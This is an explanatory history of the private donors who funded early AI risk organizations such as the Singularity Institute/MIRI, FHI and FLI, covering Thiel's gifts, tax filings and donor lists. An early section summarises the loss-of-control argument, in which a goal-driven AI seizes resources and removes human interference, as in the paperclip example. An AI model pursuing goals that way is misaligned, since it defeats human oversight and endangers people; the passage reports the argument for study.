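# The private donors who first funded work on AI risk

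## The organizations and the period before professional grantmakers

The first organized work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depended largely on private gifts. From 2000 until about 2015, most of the money came from the couple Brian and Sabine Atkins, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, the technology author James Martin, several thousand small donors and, finally, Elon Musk. Most of it went to the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

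The field was tiny, and MIRI and FHI each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2015 review by the professional grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Musk's $10 million gift to FLI that year equalled roughly five years of their combined budgets.

### AI risk and existential risk

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. People could cause this harm deliberately, by using the systems as weapons or for surveillance, or they could lose control of the systems. MIRI and FHI worked mostly on loss of control, and Open Philanthropy thought they had paid too little attention to deliberate misuse.

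The argument about losing control starts with engineers at some point building a system that can do most of the mental work humans do. The system may then improve very fast, until no human can match it. It pursues whatever goal its designers gave it, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more material and no interference from people. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, gave the example of a factory AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts first the Earth and then large parts of the universe into them. The AI doesn't need to be malicious or misunderstand what people want, because the harm comes from following the wrong goal exactly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught theorist who founded the Singularity Institute, used the name Friendly AI for the alternative, a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humans.

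An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. Bostrom proposed a similar definition in 2002. It includes a permanent worldwide tyranny but excludes disasters from which humanity recovers, however many people they kill. Besides AI, FHI studied engineered pandemics, nuclear war and supervolcanoes as possible existential risks.

Every step of the argument about AI risk was open to dispute, and Open Philanthropy's staff listed the doubtful points even though they found the risk plausible. Nobody knew when AI capable of posing this risk might arrive. Losing control of a system seems to require that it have very broad abilities and choose actions to serve a goal, but engineers might first build capable tools that don't. AI could also take a long time to go from below human level to far above it. Chess programs took decades to go from the level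 of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

### Why established funders stayed away

When Open Philanthropy's staff listed the funders of work on AI risk in 2015, they named only Elon Musk. They found five organizations in the field but had no budget figures for three of them (FLI, a new centre at Cambridge and a new study at Stanford) because they were so young. In 2010, an academic who wanted to study AI risk had no obvious programme to apply to. Open Philanthropy judged that the 2015 competition FLI ran with Musk's money was the first set of grants to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on the subject.

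Much of the explanation lies in the history of AI research, which a professor of AI who held one of the FLI grants described in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016). Early AI programs impressed people on toy problems and then failed on real ones. Funding fell and the discipline got a bad name in universities, in what researchers call the "AI winter". Those who stayed became careful and worked on narrow technical problems, where a better algorithm would earn their peers' respect. Many people in machine learning stopped calling themselves AI researchers. Talk of superintelligent machines threatened the respectability they had won back.

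Early work on AI risk also had nothing to measure. Bostrom spoke at a major AI conference in Phoenix in February 2016. On the panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, pointed out that the talk contained no data, and the audience laughed in support. He granted that this was because of the problem itself. Other researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. This was more than a year after Musk's gift, so researchers were probably no more receptive ten years earlier.

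*Facing AI extinction* (2023), a second researcher's article in *New Scientist*, reached much the same view. The researcher had assumed that colleagues had good reasons for not worrying about extinction, but concluded after ten years in the field that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Both accounts are personal, and both writers wanted their colleagues to engage more than they did. Some of those colleagues had considered the argument and found it weak. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the association that ran the Phoenix conference, doubted that a runaway increase in machine intelligence would happen, and many others thought that essential components of such a machine were still missing.

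Funding bodies generally ask specialists which questions deserve money. If the specialists avoid a question, few people apply and few are willing to review the applications, which probably explains much of the silence from governments and large foundations. There was also a reasonable argument for waiting. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so researchers who could see the problem more clearly might later make early work redundant. They weighed this against the time it takes to build a research field, and against surveys in which many AI researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years.

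A private donor could ignore all of this, because a private donor needs no panel's approval.

### The three organizations

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from the Atkinses. It was an independent US charity, unaffiliated with any university, and was originally meant to speed up the development of AI. Yudkowsky then came to fear that superintelligent systems would endanger humanity, and from 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, it concentrated on identifying and managing that danger. In 2006 it started the Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI, at first in cooperation with Stanford University and with funding from Thiel. In 2011 its offices were still four apartments in Berkeley. It sold its name and the Summit in December 2012, became MIRI in January 2013, and by 2015 described its work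 as foundational mathematical research.

Bostrom established FHI in November 2005 within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and the James Martin 21st Century School, which was named after its benefactor. FHI's researchers included Anders Sandberg, a futurist, and Toby Ord, a philosopher. The institute was set up to study big-picture questions about humanity's prospects, and AI was at first one topic among many. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, brought the subject to a wide public. Being part of Oxford gave FHI access to funders that a small charity in Berkeley would have struggled to reach, and its larger research funders came to include the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council as well as Musk. Oxford closed the institute on April 16, 2024.

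The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Tallinn founded FLI, the last of these organizations, in March 2014. It was a volunteer-run nonprofit in the Boston area that aimed to reduce existential risks, above all those from AI. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers together at a conference in Puerto Rico. It did little research of its own, but after Musk's gift it became a grantmaker. It practised regranting, in which an intermediary selects recipients and passes a donor's money on to them.

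### Personal gifts, private foundations and staffed grantmakers

The simplest way to support any of these organizations was a personal gift. The donor decides alone, owes nobody an explanation and can act within days. Many gifts are unrestricted, so the recipient can spend the money as it chooses. Such gifts can also make a charity's income vary sharply from year to year. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014 and slightly more in 2013, when a one-off donation of about $525,000 made up roughly two-fifths of the total.

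A wealthy donor may instead give through a private foundation, a separate legal body usually funded by one person or family. The Thiel Foundation, which Peter Thiel funds, is the main example in this period. Such a foundation may or may not have staff, and its founder may make every decision personally. Either way, US law requires private foundations to disclose more than other charities.

A staffed grantmaker such as Open Philanthropy employs people to choose among causes, investigate applicants and write down why they recommended a grant. Before Open Philanthropy supported FLI's 2015 competition, a program officer and a technical adviser read the first-round applications, and staff attended the meeting where the awards were decided. Open Philanthropy then published its reasons, reservations and mistakes. Most personal gifts have no comparable document, so historians have to reconstruct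 the donor's reasons from interviews and recollections.

The money behind a staffed grantmaker can still come from a single household. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (GiveWell, 2017). It became an independent organization in June 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it compares causes by their importance, how little money they already attract, and how much further funding could achieve, while most donors choose causes from personal passion or experience. The early backers of AI risk work also chose their cause that way, years before professional grantmakers took it up.

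### What a Form 990 reveals

US charities must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, and make it public. It reports income, spending and the pay of senior staff. An attachment, Schedule B, lists the larger contributors, generally those who gave more than $5,000 or, for some charities, more than 2 percent of all contributions. ECFA's *Reporting Donors on Schedule B of Form 990* explains this threshold.

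Normally only the IRS sees the names on that schedule. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require an ordinary charity to make the amounts of its contributions public but allow it to withhold the donors' names and addresses. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations* already stated the same exemption in a copy archived in January 2009. A reader of the Singularity Institute's old returns may therefore learn that somebody gave a large sum in a certain year, but not who.

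Instead of the standard Form 990, private foundations file Form 990-PF, which discloses their contributors and the grants they paid. Researchers can therefore check a gift from the Thiel Foundation against the foundation's own filing, but individual donors file no public equivalent. Gifts to FHI are even harder to trace because it was part of a British university and filed no Form 990.

The returns also contain the figures for the public support test, the tax rule that requires a public charity to get a minimum share of its money from many donors.

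Few other sources exist for checking the financial figures from the early years. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page has accountants' reviews for 2012 to 2015 and full audits, which are more demanding, only from 2016.

### The end of the period

Open Philanthropy made its first grant on AI risk in August 2015 (the award date in Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*), adding money to the competition that Musk had funded. Its first grant to MIRI followed in August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and MIRI (2016) announced it on September 6. MIRI called it the largest grant it had ever received but only its second-largest single contribution, so an earlier donor had given more at once.

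By 2015, the Singularity Institute had existed for fifteen years and FHI for ten. Coefficient Giving now dates its work on AI to that year and credits itself with having "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security, which may be a fair description of the growth that followed.

### The main donors

Most of the sums in the table below come from MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a public list that MIRI last updated on April 30, 2026. It is the most convenient record of who funded the institute, but it is easy to misread.

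The totals include donations made long after 2015. For donors who gave in the past five years, they also include "matching funds leveraged", which is money that someone else added because the donor gave. A donor whose $10,000 drew another $10,000 could be listed at $20,000. The two best-known donors, Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation, are each listed at about $1.63 million, but Tallinn's figure is a running total that includes matching funds, while the foundation is listed among past contributors. The list therefore doesn't show which of them gave more before 2015.

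MIRI's public list of contributors is also incomplete. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its history, but the list names fewer than 200, all of whom gave at least $5,000 and wished to be recognized. It omits the Atkinses, who paid for MIRI's founding. MIRI's separate account of its largest contributors mentions three anonymous cryptocurrency investors who each gave at least $500,000, all after the period covered here. None of them appears on the public list under a recognizable description. The public list credits Blake Borgeson with $510,492, but the account of donors above $500,000 omits him. Matching funds might explain the difference, but MIRI gives no reason.

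| Donor | Recipient | Years | Amount | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Singularity Institute | From 2000 | No sum on MIRI's list | Histories of the institute |
| Thiel Foundation | Singularity Institute / MIRI | Undated total; under $500 since April 2021 | $1,627,000 | MIRI's donor list |
| Jaan Tallinn | Singularity Institute / MIRI | Running total to April 2026 | $1,631,447, with matching funds | MIRI's donor list |
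| Jed McCaleb, cryptocurrency developer | Singularity Institute / MIRI | Running total to April 2026 | $773,137, with matching funds | MIRI's donor list |
| Loren Merritt, video software developer | Singularity Institute / MIRI | Running total to April 2026 | $750,000, with matching funds | MIRI's donor list |
| Edwin Evans, company co-founder | Singularity Institute / MIRI | Running total to April 2026 | $639,196, with matching funds | MIRI's donor list |
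| Richard Schwall, founder of a charity | Singularity Institute / MIRI | Running total to April 2026 | $573,730, with matching funds | MIRI's donor list |
| Blake Borgeson | MIRI | Running total to April 2026 | $510,492, with matching funds; $300,000 of it in 2016 | MIRI's donor list; MIRI's 2016 announcement |
| James Martin | Oxford school that housed FHI | From 2005 | Gift to the school as a whole | Histories of the school |
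| Elon Musk | FLI, for regranting | Announced January 2015 | $10 million | Open Philanthropy's grant page |

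## The Singularity Institute's first large donors: the Atkinses and Peter Thiel

The Atkinses' money started the Singularity Institute, but from late 2005 Peter Thiel became the donor it depended on most.

Much of the financial detail for these years comes from *SIAI* (2011), titled with the institute's initials, in which Brandon Reinhart examined the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009. Reinhart followed LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started in 2009, but he had no ties to the institute and had never given it money. The returns persuaded him to donate, and MIRI now lists him as having given $50,050. He was therefore a sympathetic reader, but he also reported filing errors and a theft, and he publicly corrected his own mistakes.

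### The Atkinses' founding money

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky founded the institute on July 27, 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Until 2006, its tax returns listed its main purpose as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI.

In spring 2001 the institute gained tax-exempt status and began accepting donations. Yudkowsky's announcement, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described the long-term plan as designing, developing and teaching a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite itself and was intended to grow into the first AI beyond human level. The institute also planned to persuade other AI projects to take up Friendly AI. The Atkinses were mainly funding an attempt to build advanced AI safely, and warning other people about it was a smaller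 part of the plan.

One early project was Flare, a programming language intended for AI work. The institute launched it in July 2001 under a developer named Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003. Staff later told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that Flare could have succeeded, but Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to solve.

The institute also paid Yudkowsky research grants in 2002, 2003 and 2004. Reinhart found a note in the returns that no public funds went into these grants because Yudkowsky was an officer of the charity. The money therefore probably came from a few insiders. The Atkinses are the obvious candidates, but this is an inference.

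Nobody appears to have published a total for the Atkinses' gifts. Reinhart had no figures for 2000 and 2001, when their money probably mattered most. The sums were probably modest. The institute held about $32,450 at the end of 2004. It could have received and spent much more by then, but it had few people to spend it on. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still telling supporters that it needed an executive director and good programmers.

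The Singularity Institute hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Thiel lived.

### Thiel's gifts from 2005 to 2010

*Peter Thiel disagrees with you* (Parloff, 2014) reports that Thiel made about $55 million when eBay bought PayPal in 2002. His first large contribution to the institute was a matching challenge, a fundraiser in which a large donor promises to equal what others give, up to a limit. It ran from December 20, 2005 to February 19, 2006 and matched $100,000 of donations. Timelines Wiki describes Thiel as leading the challenge, so other donors may have supplied part of the match.

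Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors on February 13, six days before the challenge closed. On May 13 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford, in cooperation with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Thiel also hosted a party at his San Francisco house for the second Summit, in September 2007. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* opens at that party, which drew perhaps 100 guests from the technology world.

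By then he had backed a much larger fundraiser. In May 2007 the institute announced a $400,000 matching challenge for long-term research on safe, self-improving systems, and Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* named Thiel as its backer. In his own statement, which Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) reproduced, Thiel pledged $200,000 in matching funds, and another $50,000 if donors met half of the challenge within 45 days. The institute thanked its "matching fund donors" in the plural, so Thiel had promised half of the $400,000 and other people backed the rest.

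Reinhart, however, found only $125,000 received from Thiel for 2007, exactly half of the $250,000 maximum he had pledged. The two figures are compatible, because a matching donor normally pays only as much as other people give, so Thiel would have paid less than the maximum if the challenge fell short. He could also have paid part of the pledge in 2008. Two equal payments would fit the figures, but no source confirms such an arrangement.

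Reinhart's source leaves some further doubt about the figure. He took it from the institute's 2009 return, which listed "excess" donations from several earlier years. Excess is the part of a donor's giving that is too large to count as public support in the public support test. If he copied only that part, the full gift was larger, but the round sum suggests that he had the whole gift. The better figure for what the institute received in 2007 is $125,000, though $200,000 better reflects what Thiel was willing to give.

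Thiel made his next public appeal in December 2010, when he invited a couple of hundred wealthy acquaintances to a "Breakthrough Philanthropy" evening at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. The Singularity Institute and seven other organizations each had about five minutes to describe their goals. The others included the SENS Foundation, which wanted to reverse ageing, and the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build independent cities at sea. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, Thiel's foundation promised to match every dollar the guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organization.

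The reporter guessed that 200 people attended and that Thiel might owe $1.6 million. That would have required every guest to give the full amount to all eight groups. With 200 guests, Thiel's match for the Singularity Institute could not have exceeded $200,000.

In February 2011, staff estimated that Thiel had given $250,000 over the previous year. That sum may include any match from the December event.

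MIRI lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. The first challenge, the 2007 figure from the tax return and the estimate for 2010–11 add up to at most $475,000, or 29 percent of that total, so at least $1.15 million must have come at other times. The remainder could be larger, because Thiel may have paid for the first challenge personally. He set up the foundation only in 2006, after that challenge had opened, and MIRI doesn't explain whether the foundation's total includes his personal gifts.

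### How much the institute depended on Thiel

In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Reinhart described their combined $323,000 as most of that year's donations. Zahra and Cartmell together gave $198,000, very close to the half of the matching fund that Thiel had not promised, but there is no other evidence that they were the other matching donors.

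The estimates from February 2011 suggest that the dependence lasted. Staff told Karnofsky that the institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the past year, so Thiel's $250,000 was between 36 and 50 percent of its income. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, later added that the institute had received $631,794 in 2009 and that the 2010 figure would be higher. If she was right, Thiel's share was below 40 percent.

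The institute spent about $500,000 a year. Without Thiel it would have raised $250,000 to $450,000, enough to keep a smaller version going. Its reserves would not have covered a year of spending. In *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of his analysis, Reinhart wrote that losing any major donor would force the institute to cut services. He admitted that he had been badly wrong to expect a broad base of small donors.

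For Thiel, by contrast, a gift of $250,000 would have been a small part of his foundation's giving, roughly 2 percent of the $13 million to $15 million it was giving away each year by 2014.

His name was also useful to the institute. When Karnofsky doubted that impressive people endorsed its work, staff replied that its two biggest supporters were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Some readers of Reinhart's draft thought the institute should leave the expensive Bay Area to save on salaries. Another commenter replied that it could then lose Thiel and any donors like him, and suspected that it would never have won his support if it had stayed in Atlanta.

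### Salaries, fellows and Summits

Most of the institute's money went to a few people. In February 2011 Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Their combined pay of about $226,000 was slightly less than Thiel's gift for the year.

The 2009 tax return listed $95,550 in pay for Yudkowsky, which some readers of Reinhart's draft thought high. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had counted his January 2010 pay in 2009. Reinhart judged that Yudkowsky could have earned much more as a programmer in industry. Total pay for officers jumped in 2006, the year Thiel's support became substantial, then declined while spending on programmes grew.

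The Visiting Fellows Program, which began in 2009, brought students and other promising people to live and work at the institute for weeks or months. By early 2011 it cost about $15,000 a month. All fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. Staff thought the program had almost paid for itself through the donations it attracted.

Researchers and fellows presented several papers in 2009, mostly at conferences on computing and philosophy. Carl Shulman, for example, wrote about arms control and rapid growth in machine intelligence, and Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, wrote about a mathematical problem in how an ideal AI would weigh possible outcomes. Karnofsky doubted the relevance of philosophy publications and asked for achievements that outsiders could recognize, such as patents or commercial products.

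Yudkowsky's main output was the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality that he completed in 2009. In its return for that year, the institute reported spending $83,934 on them, which was about his normal salary. The essays drew readers to LessWrong, where many of the visiting fellows first came across the institute. In December 2009 the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI for the first time.

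The institute also paid for some work on building AI. Ben Goertzel, who wanted to create a machine with general intelligence, became the institute's director of research in September 2007. In 2008 the institute supported the launch of his OpenCog project, and he worked on it there until 2010.

The Singularity Summits were its most visible activity. Timelines Wiki gives the dates and places below, and Reinhart the finances up to 2010.

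| Year | Dates | Place | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | May 13 | Stanford University | Free to attend |
| 2007 | September 8–9 | San Francisco | Free to attend; reported cost $101,577 |
| 2008 | October 25 | San Jose | First year with entrance fees and sponsors |
| 2009 | October 3–4 | New York | Fees and sponsorship kept pace with rising costs |
| 2010 | August 14–15 | San Francisco | First surplus |
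| 2011 | October 15–16 | New York | No figure in Reinhart's analysis |
| 2012 | October 13–14 | San Francisco | Institute sold the Summit in December |

In the early years, donors paid for a free conference. After 2008 its visitors and sponsors covered more of the cost, and by 2011 staff said it made a small profit. Reinhart considered the Summit a clear success because it attracted press coverage and made an unfamiliar subject more respectable, but he had no measure of either effect and said that conferences were difficult to evaluate. Karnofsky noticed that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few of them explicitly endorsed the institute's mission.

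### The theft found in 2009

In November 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had embezzled money. On its return for the year, it reported that $118,803 had been stolen, which was 19 percent of its receipts and nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007.

Willey found the discrepancies during an internship she had begun in September. The institute made her chief compliance officer by the end of the year and chief operating officer in April 2010. It took legal action and eventually recovered some of the money. When Reinhart published his analysis, the institute was still seeking restitution.

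The theft reduced the institute's reserves. It also exposed weak controls at a charity whose annual income was already above half a million dollars. One commenter on Reinhart's draft asked why a contractor had access to so much money and whether the institute still allowed this.

Reinhart also found bookkeeping errors. The opening balance for 2006 was $70,179 lower than it should have been, judging by the previous year's return. He traced most of this to programme expenses of about $72,000 that the institute had apparently failed to include in full, and concluded that no money was missing. Such errors are a reason to treat the institute's early accounts as approximate.

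### Why Thiel gave

In a standard donor's endorsement for the 2007 challenge, Thiel called the ideas of a singularity and Friendly AI powerful and relevant, and praised the institute's "unique contributions". He was more personal on a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Summit. The New Atlantis reported that he had known from an early age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he learned about the Singularity, he found it natural to join the effort and "save the world".

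At the 2010 fundraiser, Thiel gave a broader reason that applied to all eight groups. He distinguished "extensive" technologies, which copy things that already work, from "intensive" ones, which make the best existing things dramatically better. He argued that anyone attempting an intensive technology would look strange because nobody had done it before. On this view, the institute's poor standing among AI researchers was no reason to refuse it money, and might even count in its favour.

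He also used gifts to attract attention, and told Parloff in 2014 that a good cause should both do some good on its own and raise awareness of wider problems. The one that concerned him most was slow technological progress outside computing. He feared that without major breakthroughs, growth would stop and political conflict would follow. That conflict could end in what he had called a "secular apocalypse" in a 2007 essay, meaning human extinction through nuclear war, disease or some other disaster.

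Thiel also feared extinction, at least in these years, but he thought too little technology was a major cause of the danger. The Singularity Institute could appeal to him as long as it promised to build something extraordinary and make it safe. His investment in the AI company DeepMind fits the same preference for people who build things.

### Thiel's break with the institute

Thiel gradually had less contact with the institute's circle. In 2012 he put $500,000 into MetaMed, a medical research company that Vassar started when he left the institute. In 2013 he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit, a meeting of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. In August 2024 *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a post on LessWrong, described him as an early funder who had hardly been active in that community for about a decade.

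Thiel gave his own account in a talk at the Oxford Union in January 2023. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) contains a rough transcript of the passage. Thiel recalled that around 2003 people still expected AI to turn out well, though they knew it was dangerous and wanted to make it friendly. He remembered the institute as "accelerationist", eager for faster progress with a little caution.

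By 2015, Thiel said, the group's people no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward as fast, and it had turned into an "escapist Burning Man camp", a reference to the annual festival in the Nevada desert. He said its outlook had gone from transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, to something close to Luddism. A post from April 2022 confirmed his suspicion. In it, Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy and declared that humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests.

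His criticism then became religious. In February 2024, on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, he said that effective altruists and "East Bay rationalists" were much closer to Calvinism than to reason. He said they presented themselves as rational but inwardly believed they could never be right about anything.

In June 2025 Thiel connected concern about existential risk to the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who opposes Christ. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quoted him telling the columnist Ross Douthat that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about Armageddon and existential risk "nonstop". In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, the investor Joe Lonsdale highlighted the political side of Thiel's argument in the same interview, that people's default answer to all such risks was "one-world governance".

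That autumn Thiel gave a series of lectures on the subject. The Washington Post obtained audio of the whole series, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. In the first lecture Thiel said that in this century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He said it would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer", as The Week's *Religion* quoted him, meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the second lecture, which Reason (2025) also quoted, he called Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they argued for a world government to stop science. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) described the legionnaire as central to Thiel's thinking and gave Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

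A secular reader can follow the argument behind the religious language. People who fear extinction want strict limits on dangerous technology. The limits work only if they apply everywhere, so somebody must have the power to enforce them worldwide. A tyrant could then take over that power, and no free country would remain outside his reach.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent worldwide tyranny, so the two men agree that such an outcome would be a catastrophe. They differ over which danger deserves more weight. Thiel's argument is a reason to be careful about global controls, but not a reason to think that advanced AI is safe.

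### MIRI's record and Thiel's account

The institute's early documents support part of what Thiel remembered. In 2001 it planned to build the first superhuman AI itself, and as late as 2010 it backed Goertzel's attempt to create general intelligence. A donor who arrived in 2005 could reasonably have believed that he was funding an effort to build AI. MIRI later moved very far from that goal.

Thiel's date for the change is less convincing, because the institute had become cautious long before 2015. From the beginning, its mission included making AI Friendly. In 2007 it rewrote the mission to emphasize "safe, stable" systems, and in 2010 it added the goal of improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology. Thiel gave the institute $250,000 in the year before the February 2011 interview, in which staff told Karnofsky that they hesitated to produce patents or commercial software because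 knowledge that helped people build general AI could be dangerous and could work directly against their mission.

Thiel may not have followed such details closely, or he may have accepted caution as long as the group still hoped to build something. MIRI's call to stop came more recently, and he is right that it departs from the project he first funded.

MIRI's current president, Nate Soares, set out that position in an October 2026 interview, though he was not answering Thiel. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reported that he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems and researchers to work on specialized uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. Thiel's phrase about stopping "all science" misdescribes this demand, which is to stop one kind of technology. Soares put the chance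 that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 50 percent, but said he did not think it inevitable and was doing everything he could to prevent it.

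## Small donors to the Singularity Institute and MIRI

Brandon Reinhart had found no broad base of small donors at the Singularity Institute, but one did exist a few years later. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) breaks down its income for the twelve months from March 2013. Peter Thiel gave $250,000, Jaan Tallinn gave $100,000, and the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb gave $525,000. All other individuals gave about $690,000, including corporate matching from their employers. That was nearly twice what Thiel and Tallinn gave together, and about 42 percent of the year's total. Grantmakers gave nothing, and MIRI had only begun applying to them in late 2013.

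By April 2026 MIRI had counted 4,813 contributors over its whole history, but it doesn't say how many gave before 2016. The best figure for the size of the donor base at the end of this period comes from MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser, its largest up to then, in which 263 donors gave $631,957 (Soares 2015). The average gift was about $2,400, though a few large gifts probably raised the average. The fundraiser brought in almost exactly as much as the Singularity Institute had received in all of 2009.

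### Programmers, company founders and bloggers

Five lesser-known donors each have totals above $500,000 on MIRI's list. Those running totals may overstate what each person had given by 2015, but fundraising posts from the period show when some of the gifts were made.

| Donor | Background | Listed total | Gifts before 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb | Created the Mt. Gox exchange and Ripple | $773,137 | $525,000 in cryptocurrency, 2013 |
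| Loren Merritt | Developed x264, software that compresses video | $750,000 | Dates unknown |
| Edwin Evans | Co-founded the company Linc Global | $639,196 | Shared a $125,000 match with Tallinn in winter 2010–11; helped back the summer 2011 match |
| Rick Schwall | Founded the charity Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | $573,730 | Helped back the summer 2011 match |
| Blake Borgeson | Co-founded the drug-discovery company Recursion | $510,492 | At most $210,492, because $300,000 came in 2016 |

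McCaleb's is the only large gift in the table with both a date and an amount. Evans and Schwall were giving by 2011, but nobody published how much each contributed to the matching funds.

Many people further down the list wrote software or blogs. Stephan T. Lavavej, who maintained Microsoft's standard library for the C++ programming language, gave a total of $15,000. Scott Siskind, a psychiatrist who became the best-known blogger to come out of LessWrong, gave $45,500. Some donors also worked in the field they were funding. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, gave $33,104, and Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, gave $33,230. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, who later joined MIRI's research staff, made the gift that completed the winter 2013 fundraiser three weeks early. He told MIRI (2013) that the money came from his "altruism tip jar".

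The list is incomplete for mid-sized donors too. It leaves out Robert Zahra, who gave nearly as much as Thiel in 2007.

Some of these people gave to support the institute's teaching of rationality, meaning techniques for reasoning and making decisions, rather than its work on AI. The institute taught rationality until 2012, then set up the Center for Applied Rationality as a separate organization. MIRI reported that some of these donors moved to the new centre, as planned. MIRI's own fundraising still grew by about 75 percent in 2013, although it warned that the organization had changed so much that comparison with earlier years was difficult.

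### McCaleb's gift and other early cryptocurrency

McCaleb gave XRP, the Ripple payment network's currency, which was then second only to Bitcoin in total market value. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* put the gift at roughly $500,000, while MIRI put it at $525,000 using that day's exchange rate. By either figure, it was the largest single donation MIRI had received. It is probably also the contribution that still ranked ahead of Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant in 2016.

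The gift's dollar value was uncertain because MIRI could not sell everything at once and the price moved sharply. In January 2014 MIRI (2014) invited its supporters to buy some of the XRP, since it held more than made sense for a charity's reserves. By March 27 it had sold about a quarter for roughly $227,000, compared with about $131,000 for the same amount on the day of the gift. It remained cautious about the rest and said only that it could plausibly end up with $525,000 or more.

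MIRI expected this money and a successful fundraiser to pay for the start of a full-time Friendly AI research team. By April 2014 it had three full-time researchers.

McCaleb later explained in *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters* that he supported the institute because he expected human-level AI to arrive much sooner than people had imagined and to be transformational, for better or worse.

Another early adopter, Marius van Voorden, gave through Bitcoin. His listed total is $71,461, with no date. The much larger gifts from holders of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, began in 2017.

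### LessWrong, Harry Potter and the visiting fellows

In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in the previous year how they first heard of it. About 35 people answered. Of these, 21 had found MIRI through Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed. Four more had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction about a Harry who studies magic scientifically. He published it in chapters between February 2010 and March 2015.

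Yudkowsky's writing had therefore reached about 25 of the 35. The 21 who came through the blogs must have given a total of at least $63,000 in 2013. The institute had reported spending about $84,000 on his essays in 2009. If most of those readers would otherwise never have heard of the institute, the essays probably brought in at least as much as they cost within a few years, even without counting any smaller gifts.

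The survey left out everyone who gave less than $3,000, so it may not describe the typical small donor, and some of those asked didn't reply. But its findings were consistent with the staff's experience. MIRI found it very difficult to get donations from people who had not already spent time around effective altruism, rationality or the idea of existential risk. It decided to send most new contacts to those communities first and ask for money later.

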